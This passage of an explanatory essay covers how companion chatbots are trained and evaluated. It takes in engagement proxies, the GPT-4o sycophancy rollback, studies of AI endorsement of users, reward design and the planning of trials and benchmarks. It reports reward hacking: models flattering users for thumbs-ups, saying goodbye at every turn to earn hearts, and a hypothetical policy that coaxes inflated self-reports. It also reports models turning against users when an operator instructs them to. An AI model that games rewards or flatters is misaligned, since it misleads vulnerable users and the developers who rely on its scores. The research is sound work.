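The model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Users may have cared more about avoiding bad replies than about having a reason to keep typing. So even a company that cares only about engagement can choose a poor proxy for it.

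### What companies have disclosed since

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calls Character.AI's and Replika's training methods opaque and describes in detail how Meta trained a competing product, the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's stated goal was engagement, which the team divided into breadth (how regularly people use the characters) and depth (how much they use them when they do). The team tested eight successive versions on randomly chosen users for a week each. Seven did better than the version before, and the largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

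Unlike Chai, Meta retrained the chatbot itself, relying mainly on paid annotators who compared two replies and chose the more engaging one. Nie and colleagues also built models to predict what users would do, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes or tap a thumbs-up, but concluded that these predictions were too easy to game. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot was thanking them and wishing them good night, so a system trained on predicted thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. Users tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and press it when they got their answer, which favored long answers over useful questions. The team used these predictions only to help select training examples.

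Even the annotators' preferences caused trouble when the team optimized too hard for them. The textbook chapter *Over optimization* describes how a reward model's scores can keep rising during training after the real results have begun to fall. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored the replies from Meta's version 12 above the previous version's 71% of the time, higher than the usual range of 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, scored them higher only 44% of the time. Users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, and the chatbot used far more emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

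That safeguard protects engagement. Nie and colleagues also track safety, tone and how faithfully a character keeps to its description, but not loneliness or time spent with other people.

Developers of companion systems have also tried to build reward models that are harder to game. *Echo-N1* (2025) argues that companionship has no correct answer to check against and that models readily exploit a reward consisting of a single predicted score. It instead uses a language model that reasons about each reply when judging it. Such a judge might detect an empty "good night," but it has access only to the conversation, so it can't determine whether the user phoned anyone afterward.

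### When approval is the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after it had reached everyone. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

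OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. A few expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI judges such trials partly by how often people press thumbs-up, which the new reward had trained the model to increase.

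Sycophancy can also affect how people treat each other. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorse a user's actions, and found that they did so 49% more often than people. On posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The endorsement was often subtle. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The reply described this as "unconventional" and attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

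Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, thought its replies were better, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in conflicts where the forum had judged them wrong, and the effects on their judgment were larger.

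These experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They show that endorsement and disapproval have different effects, but not that a sycophantic chatbot is worse than no chatbot. Some of the people who described their own conflicts may have been in the right and had no reason to apologize. The researchers measured intentions after a single exchange, and "dependence" in the paper's title means trust and a wish to return, which is much weaker than needing the system.

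The 49% figure also depends on which people serve as the human baseline. Shaoshuai Meng raised questions about this in a letter to *Science*. Cheng and colleagues agree in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single baseline is right, since people expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser and an assistant. Meng accepts that preference training produces sycophancy, which he calls a "predictable by-product" in a passage that Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes.

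The most important result for a developer is that people preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair the relationship. A reward model trained on their ratings would learn to favor such replies. Making the system sound less friendly wouldn't solve this. Cheng and colleagues compared warm and neutral versions of the same advice and found no detectable effect of tone on whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship.

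### One outcome, thousands of replies

Rewarding the system for what happens to Ruth's relationships instead would raise the credit-assignment problem, which is the difficulty of working out which replies contributed to the outcome. If she reads 30 replies an evening for 90 days and ends up seeing her family less, the developer has one result for 2,700 replies. Penalizing them all equally would penalize a good answer about tomato blight as much as a reply agreeing that her sister was selfish. Ruth may also have seen her family less because her sister was ill or the buses stopped running.

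More users help, because accidents of this kind tend to average out. But with 10,000 users, the developer has 27 million replies and only 10,000 results. That could be enough to compare two versions of a system or to learn whether one common habit does harm, but not to judge each of the many small choices that make up a conversation.

Slow results also go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained the same model on messages sent to the latest version and, separately, on messages sent to earlier versions. Depth of engagement was 10.6% higher with the recent messages. Meta released its eight versions in about nine months. At that pace, a developer who waits three months for a result learns how well a version worked only after it has been replaced.

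### Three ways to train on a slow outcome

Anderson and colleagues describe three remedies, from least to most expensive. The first is to score each reply for behavior that psychologists have linked to wellbeing. A rater or another model could check whether a reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites her to consider someone else's point of view, or comforts her without endorsing her account of events. Cheng and colleagues' findings give some support to the second check, because the sycophantic replies in their experiments were much less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

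Markers, such as a question about how the other person feels, provide a score for every reply, but someone has to show that they lead to better relationships. The developer would have to assign the behavior at random and wait to see whether relationships improve. A correlation wouldn't be enough, because a user who welcomes a question about her sister's feelings may already be on the way to making up with her. Markers are also easy to imitate. A system could end every message with "How do you think she sees it?" and keep scoring well long after the user had stopped reading the question.

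A more expensive remedy is to train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from a conversation that is still going on. The developer then rewards each reply by how much it changes the prediction:

*reward for a reply* = *prediction after it* − *prediction before it*

Suppose Ruth has three contacts a week with other people, and the model first predicts that she will still have three in the spring. The system asks about her sister's operation, and the prediction rises to 3.4. It helps her plan a call, and the prediction rises to 3.9. A chat about the garden leaves it unchanged. In the spring, she has four. The rewards are 0.4, 0.5 and 0, plus a final 0.1 for the difference between the last prediction and the actual number. They add up to 1, which is the number of weekly contacts she gained.

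The sum always works out this way because each later prediction is added once and subtracted once, leaving the real result minus the initial prediction, which was fixed before the system wrote anything. A mistaken prediction along the way can therefore credit the wrong reply, but it can't give a worse outcome a higher total. Anderson and colleagues recommend this technique, called potential-based shaping, for that reason. They add that it only helps assign credit, and the developer must still decide which outcome to predict.

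The guarantee no longer holds if the developer never collects the real result. The total reward is then the last prediction minus the first, and the system can earn it by producing conversations that look promising. It might get Ruth to promise every evening that she'll phone tomorrow. Companies may be tempted by this shortcut because predictions are available immediately. Recommendation systems already use similar predictions for engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes one that predicts what a user will do after opening a recommended item, as a stand-in for whether she will come back. The same method would work for friendships only if someone kept asking users about their friends.

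The most demanding remedy is to compare whole conversations, or months of them, and train the system to prefer those that ended better. Anderson and colleagues give the example of favoring conversations that left people with less regret over those that ended with "I wish I'd seen it sooner." The developer then doesn't have to decide which reply made the difference. But each comparison takes months to collect, and two users differ in much more than what their chatbots wrote. If Ruth ends the year closer to her sister than another woman does to hers, the reason may be the sisters rather than the chatbots. The developer would need many pairs of users who began in similar situations and were randomly assigned different versions of the chatbot.

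All three remedies require following up with users, at least until researchers have validated the markers. Critics object that follow-ups are sparse and biased, and that collecting them at scale could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and want it to be voluntary and minimal. They reply that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which may also shape people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits those effects.

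### Ruth's case in numbers

Suppose the developer has solved the measurement problem and must choose between two policies, or ways for the system to respond to Ruth. Policy A comforts her and keeps her company. Policy B also comforts her, but sometimes asks about her sister or suggests a visit. In this invented example, over three months, A raises her average mood by 8 points out of 100 and lowers her contacts with other people by 2 a week. B raises her mood by 5 points and her contacts by 1 a week.

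| Reward | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood alone | 8 | 5 | A |
| Mood + *w* × contacts | 8 − 2*w* | 5 + *w* | B, if *w* is more than 1 |
| Mood, provided contacts don't fall | Ruled out | 5 | B |
| Mood + *w* × contacts, when A coaxes a report of +1 | 8 + *w* | 5 + *w* | A, at every *w* |

If the reward is mood alone, A wins by 3 points. To count contacts too, the developer can add them to mood with a weight, *w*, the number of mood points one weekly contact is worth. The policies tie when 8 − 2*w* = 5 + *w*, which gives *w* = 1. If the developer thinks an extra weekly contact is worth more than one point of mood, B wins.

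The tie at *w* = 1 depends on the units, as does the exchange rate between pleasure and friendship. If the app measured mood from 0 to 10, the policies would tie at *w* = 0.1.

A constraint removes the need for an exchange rate. The developer trains the model to raise mood as far as possible without letting contacts fall, which rules out A. But a policy then earns no extra reward for increasing contacts. Suppose policy C raises mood by 7 and leaves contacts unchanged. C meets the constraint and beats B by 2 points, although only B brings Ruth more company. With a weighted sum, B would beat C whenever *w* was more than 2.

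The developer must also specify whether the rule against reducing contacts applies to each user or only to the average. If it applies only to the average, training can raise average mood by 6, instead of the 5 achieved by B alone, by giving policy A to a third of users and B to the rest. Average contacts don't change, because the loss of 2 for each user given A cancels the gain of 1 for each user given B. This satisfies the rule even though every user given A sees fewer people. A rule for each user would prevent this, but it would need reliable data on each of them.

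Everything so far assumes that the developer knows how many contacts Ruth has. Suppose instead that the app asks her, and that policy A has learned to ask warmly, reminding her of every card and wave over the fence. She reports one more contact a week when she actually has two fewer. A now scores 8 + *w* and B scores 5 + *w*, so A scores 3 points higher whatever the weight, and it also satisfies the constraint.

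Smaller exaggerations also do damage. If Ruth reports no change under A, B wins only when *w* is more than 3. If she reports an increase of half a contact, *w* must be more than 6. If A led her to report +2, raising *w* would help A, because it would give more weight to the number that A inflates. A developer who sees actual contacts falling and responds by giving the reported figure more weight would make the system worse.

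Phone records would be harder to inflate than Ruth's memory, but a system could still learn to prompt ten-second calls. The developer can make gaming harder by using several sources and having someone other than the system ask the questions.

### Weights and constraints in practice

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Meta rewarded its general assistant with a weighted sum of helpfulness (weight 0.7), safety (0.3) and the predicted chance that a user would react to a reply with a heart. Users leave hearts on only about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people whose early chats contained more of them were more likely to still be using the assistant a week or two later.

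When the reward gave hearts a weight of 0.1, users gave 9.7% more of them and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. At a weight of 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. Hearts rose most when people used the assistant as a companion, in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

At the higher weight, the assistant also learned to say goodbye too soon, because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some chats the assistant said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A reward for time spent chatting would also tend to make a system ignore whether the user wants to leave, but by teaching it to obstruct goodbyes, as several companion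 apps do.

Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying different weights and choosing the lower one. They suggest that a constraint would work better, but leave it for future work. The system would earn credit for hearts only when its reply also scored high for helpfulness, so a goodbye would earn credit if the user was leaving but not if she had just said hello.

A weighted sum has another weakness, which probably contributed to the GPT-4o failure. Adding a new reward reduces the influence of the existing ones, even if their weights stay the same, because the model can now raise its total score by gaining more of the new reward than it loses of the old. A constraint would not have weakened like this. If OpenAI had been able to measure sycophancy and had required it to stay below a fixed level, a reward for thumbs-ups could have changed the model's behavior only within that limit.

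Engineers often enforce a constraint by using a weight that they adjust during training. The weight starts at zero, rises whenever the model breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare. In Ruth's case, it would rise until it passed 1 and B took over from A. With a constraint, the developer has to decide only which losses are unacceptable, rather than how much every contact gained or lost should count.

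That makes constraints the better way for a companion system to protect people's relationships. Under a rule that contacts must not fall, the system could leave the contented man alone, since he sees nobody and has no contacts to lose. A weighted sum would reward the system for every walk it talked him into. Weights suit qualities that a user would willingly trade off, such as brevity and thoroughness. Anderson and colleagues propose using both. They would score qualities such as support and truthfulness separately, weight the scores according to the role the user has chosen, and set firm limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement.

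### Written principles

A count of contacts doesn't show whether contact fell for a good reason or a bad one. If Ruth's sister moves in next door, their phone calls will drop to almost nothing, and a constraint on calls would count this as a serious harm. If Ruth decides to stop seeing a relative who bullies her, the system would lose reward for helping her. A developer can describe such cases more easily in words than in a formula. The developer might write a principle that the system should support the relationships Ruth values, not present itself as a substitute for them, and believe her when she says she wants to see less of someone.

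To train on a principle like this, the developer has people or another model grade replies against its text, then uses the grades as a reward. Every reply gets a score without a three-month wait. But this method has the same weakness as per-turn markers, because a grader sees what the system wrote to Ruth but not what she did next.

A principle also has no effect unless something in training or testing enforces it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update, and OpenAI concluded that it needed evaluations to back up its stated goals. As an emergency fix, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. This reduced much of the harm within hours, but the company still withdrew the model. Anderson and colleagues doubt that measures outside training can solve the problem for long, because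 a model trained on approval will still tend toward the behavior those measures are meant to prevent.

Developers can also train a character directly by giving a model many examples of how a patient or candid companion would respond. They hope the character will carry over to situations the examples don't cover. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, character trained this way is more robust than character that comes only from instructions. The book adds that, as of 2026, researchers don't know the main trade-offs of character training or exactly how to study it.

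Meta's results suggest that such training carries over only partly to a broader range of conversations. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% in conversations where testers mildly challenged the model. On a broader set of conversations, it fell only from about 27% to 16% across all 15 versions. The two comparisons cover different versions, so they aren't strictly equivalent.

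Reward models have the same problem. Nie and colleagues trained one on preferences collected up to September 2024. On live chats from that period, it picked the annotators' preferred reply 61% of the time. On live chats from the October batch, its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. Adding the new data raised accuracy on that batch to 64%. A developer who trained a reward model on conversations about Ruth's quarrel with her sister would need new judgments before relying on it in conversations about a new neighbor or her sister's death.

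## Testing whether the target was well chosen

A reward model can predict people's judgments accurately and still push a system toward the wrong goal. To check for this, a developer needs to run a trial in which people use the system for months, and measure outcomes not used in training. If the proxy didn't rise, the training failed. If the proxy rose but the target didn't, as when Ruth reports more calls than she makes, the proxy was poor. If the target rose as intended but something else that matters to Ruth got worse, the target was badly chosen.

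### Name the held-out measures first

The developer should choose the held-out measures before training starts, because afterward she will be tempted to pick the ones that came out well. If she tracks ten unrelated outcomes and the system affects none of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰). *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* (Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh, 2019) reviewed 27 randomized trials. All of them reported some positive result, but most also had measures that showed no difference or favored the alternative treatment.

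The measures should cover benefits that the system was not trained to produce. For a system trained to improve Ruth's mood, they might be a loneliness scale, a contact diary, her sleep, and whether she still approves of her use of the system after a two-week break. Knox and colleagues' hypotheses suggest other measures, since each links a trait of companion systems, such as making users feel protective, to a harm that researchers could look for. The diary should also record how contacts felt, because a count of calls would miss the effect reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Ruth's sister could also report how often the two of them talk, since the system cannot directly influence her answer.

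The developer then writes down which results would make her abandon the target and publishes the plan so that others can see any later changes. Zhao and colleagues, who paid ChatGPT users to give up AI, changed their main statistical model after registering their plan. They disclosed the change and showed that an analysis closer to the original gave similar estimates.

### Choose what to compare the system with

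| Comparison group | What a difference would show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No companion | The effect of the system together with the attention and expectations that come with it | Which of these made the difference |
| A daily journal | Whether chatting does more than a few minutes of reflection | Whether a person would have done better |
| A human peer | Whether the system can match company from a person | Whether either is better than nothing |
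| The same device, switched off | What the device's responses add to an object and a visit | Whether the object or the visit helps |
| An earlier version | Whether the update was an improvement | Whether users would be better off with neither |

The two-week student trial used a journal and a human peer as comparisons, and the Queensland trial of PARO used a switched-off seal. To test a target, the developer needs one more comparison. She trains two systems from the same starting model, rewarding one for mood alone and the other for mood with a rule against reducing the user's contact with other people. She keeps everything else the same and randomly assigns users to the two systems. She still needs a group with no companion, because both systems might do harm.

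People in a comparison group who get nothing know it, and they may drop out of the study or give gloomier answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked their comparison group to go without AI for one day, so that both groups made some sacrifice.

### Set the duration, the subgroups and the stopping rule

A trial has to outlast the novelty of the system, since the early advantages of PARO's robotics and of warmer chatbots both shrank within weeks. Only 6 of the 27 robot trials followed people after the program ended, for 2 to 12 weeks. Some effects also appear late. In Zhao and colleagues' study, participants who had gone without AI for longer felt more competent and more autonomous than the others two weeks after the ban ended, by 0.18 standard deviations on both measures. Neither difference was detectable when the ban ended. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may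 deepen distress over time* describes research covering two years, in which emotional reliance seemed to deepen in stages.

Six months seems a reasonable minimum for a study of something people may use for years, with measurements at one, three and six months. Participants must keep the same version throughout, even if the company releases a new one every month.

The developer should also decide in advance which subgroups to compare. Sahandi and Banks note that effects vary with age, attachment style and pattern of use. The developer should also group users by how many people they can call on. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, while hours of daily use made no difference, so a developer who looked only at daily use would have missed this variation.

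Finally, she needs a rule for stopping early. Checking the results five times and stopping at the first significant difference raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. The usual remedy is to demand much stronger evidence at early checks. She can reasonably demand less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and people outside the company should decide whether to stop.

Individual participants need protection as well, including those who lose a companion. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) cites a study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom said without prompting that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Researchers who take a companion away from people like these must give them someone to call and be ready to withdraw them from the trial.

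### Work out how many people to recruit

The number of people a trial needs depends on *d*, the smallest difference between groups that the developer wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

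| Effect (*d*) | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |

These numbers are for people who finish. If a fifth drop out, the developer must recruit 2,000 people per group to end up with 1,600.

The median robot trial in the 2019 review had 34 participants. With 17 in each group, it could reliably detect only a very large effect, about 0.97, and an observed difference would have to be at least 0.7 to be significant. If a robot's true effect were 0.2, the average Masi and colleagues found in randomized trials of loneliness programs, such a trial would detect it less than one time in ten. When it did, it would overstate the effect at least threefold.

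Trials that randomize whole care homes need even more people, because residents of one home share staff, meals and routines, which tends to make their outcomes similar. With 15 residents per home and a modest correlation of 0.05 between outcomes within each home, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7, from 64 people per group to 109.

Researchers can also get more information from each person. Someone who is lonely in March is usually lonely in June, so adjusting for starting scores removes much of the noise. If the two scores correlate at 0.7, the trial needs only about half as many people (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Zhao and colleagues planned their trial of 625 people to detect an effect of 0.3, but they measured loneliness up to five times and found a significant effect of 0.10. Judging from their reported *p*-value, the trial had 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.13.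 A significant effect so close to the smallest a trial can reliably detect is more likely than most to be an overestimate, so this result needs a larger replication.

Small effects matter when a system has millions of users. Suppose 20% of 10 million users are lonely by some cutoff, and a new version makes everyone lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the share above the cutoff rises to about 23%, which is some 290,000 more people, though hardly any of them would notice the change. A care home could never run a trial large enough to detect this, but a company with 10 million users could easily recruit the 3,200 people required. With a million people in each group, though, even a trivial effect of 0.004 standard deviations would usually be statistically significant, so the developer should state beforehand what size of effect is too small to matter.

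### Guard against dropout, seasons and coached answers

A larger sample doesn't correct the bias that dropouts can cause. Suppose 100 people get a companion and 100 don't. In the companion group, 80 finish the study and 48 of them feel better, which is 60%. In the other group, 90 finish and 45 feel better, which is 50%, so the companion seems to help. But if none of the 20 missing companion users improved and all 10 missing people in the other group did, the true figures are 48% and 55%. Calculating this worst case shows how much the conclusion depends on the missing participants. The best protection is to keep phoning people after they stop using the system.

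Seasonal changes in loneliness are easier to control for. If everyone is lonelier in January, two groups studied at the same time will both show it, and the difference between them will be unaffected. A trial that compares December users with March users could mistake a seasonal change for an effect of the companion. Even when the groups run simultaneously, the companion's effect may depend on the season. For example, a companion that displaces family visits can displace more of them at Christmas than in February, so enrolling people throughout the year gives an average that better represents the whole year.

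The system under test can also influence what people say about it. An outsider should therefore ask the questions, which was not the case in the ElliQ survey, and compare the answers with evidence the system can't change by persuading the user, such as an account from the user's sister. This matters most when one system in a trial is more charming than the other, because it may then score higher on every questionnaire.

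### Check whether isolated users are worse off

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, *Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) proposes a "rich-get-richer" model. As SmarterArticles explains, people with strong networks tend to use a companion as a supplement, for instance to rehearse a hard conversation. Isolated people are more likely to use it as a substitute, and may then lose social skills for lack of practice. The model is a hypothesis to test, since the paper organizes existing evidence and reports no new trial.

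The hypothesis has a precedent in a 2002 study by the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues, which found that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less support. But the hypothesis contradicts the social compensation hypothesis, which holds that people with few ties have the most to gain. A developer who can't predict which group is at risk has more reason to report results for both.

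Suppose a system improves wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations for the 90% of users who have plenty of company, but lowers it by 0.50 for the 10% who are isolated. The average change is 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.50 = +0.04, a small success. The system would fail if the developer instead required that no subgroup named in advance, such as isolated users, end up worse off by more than, say, 0.1.

Enforcing the rule takes many more people, because detecting a difference between the effects on two equally large subgroups takes four times the sample needed to detect an average effect of the same size. If only a tenth of participants are isolated, the required sample is about eleven times as large. The developer should therefore recruit enough isolated users to make up half the trial, then weight the results to match the real user base when calculating the average. She should also check the confidence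 interval for the isolated group, because an estimate of zero with an interval from −0.4 to +0.4 doesn't show that they are safe.

### What benchmarks can and can't replace

A benchmark scores a model's replies to prepared situations, which takes hours instead of months and puts no users at risk. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built one such benchmark, *INTIMA*, from 53 Reddit posts about companionship with AI. They identified 31 kinds of behavior, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and produced 368 test messages. A language model then judged whether each reply reinforced companionship (for example, through flattery or claims of human feeling) or maintained boundaries (for example, by admitting to being software or suggesting human support).

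All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested reinforced companionship more often than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 reinforced it most and Phi-4 least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users expressed love or friendship, but it and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries when users disclosed grief or loneliness. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken when users are most vulnerable, though this was less true of o3-mini and Phi-4.

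A developer might dispute some of the scoring. INTIMA counts follow-up questions that prolong a chat as a retention strategy, so a system that asked Ruth how the call with her sister went could lose points. The original test also relied on one judge and one reply per message. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused INTIMA with three judging models and took the majority label. All three disagreed in only 1.57% of cases, though models can agree because they share a bias.

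HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, tests how easily an operator could turn a model against its users. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* describes 800 scenarios used to score models on qualities such as honesty, respect for attention and long-term wellbeing. ForkLog reports that the 15 models tested behaved acceptably by default, but 10 became harmful when given a simple instruction to disregard human interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 stayed prosocial under pressure. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the test remains relevant because many companion apps add their own instructions to another company's model.

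The broadest of these tests, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), drew 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks and ran ten leading models through 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. The models showed the desired behavior in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided the harmful behavior in only 53.1% of the others. According to the MIT Media Lab, which helped build the benchmark, the most common weakness was in supporting users' own learning and agency. In 83.3% of the cases that human experts reviewed, a majority agreed with the automated judge. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time, so this is about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

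Nobody appears to have shown that a model's score on any of these benchmarks predicts how its users fare. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues leave that link to future research. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer models increased attachment but did no detectable harm to emotional or social health over four weeks. Those models would presumably do worse on INTIMA, so a companionship score may predict attachment better than it predicts wellbeing.

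Six turns is also a short test for a companion that someone may talk to every evening for a year. Anderson and colleagues want tests of whether repeated conversations increase regret, entrench a belief or deepen reliance. For systems marketed for wellbeing, they want the results published next to the helpfulness scores. Simulated users can show whether a model keeps encouraging reliance, but not whether real people lose touch with their family, so a good score can justify starting a trial but can't replace it.

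### Patterns that point to a fault

Once the results are in, the combination of measures that moved is more informative than any one of them.

| Pattern | Likely fault | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Mood up, contacts down | The target was too narrow, and the system is displacing people | Whether users wanted to lose those contacts |
| Reports up, behavior unchanged | The system has learned to improve answers | The same questions, asked by an outsider |
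| Contacts up, loneliness unchanged | The proxy counts trivial contacts | How long the calls last and how they feel |
| Contacts up, sense of choice down | The system is nagging or shaming people | Transcripts in which users declined a suggestion |
| Use up, enjoyment down | The system is creating dependence | Whether users can stop for a week without distress |
| Stress readings down, activity down | The system calms people by having them do less | What they have stopped doing |
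| Early gains that fade | Novelty | The difference between groups in the last month |
| Average up, isolated users down | The reward ignores how benefits are distributed | Whether these users have replaced people with the system |
| Both groups improve equally | The season, the attention, or recovery that would have happened anyway | A group with no companion |
| Benchmark score up, users no better off | The model has learned the test, or the trial was too small | The confidence interval, then new scenarios |

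Each pattern can have an innocent explanation, so a researcher should ask users about it. If many of the users whose social contact fell say they miss the people they no longer see, a more accurate mood measure won't help, because the system did what its developer trained it to do. The developer should change the target before training the next version.
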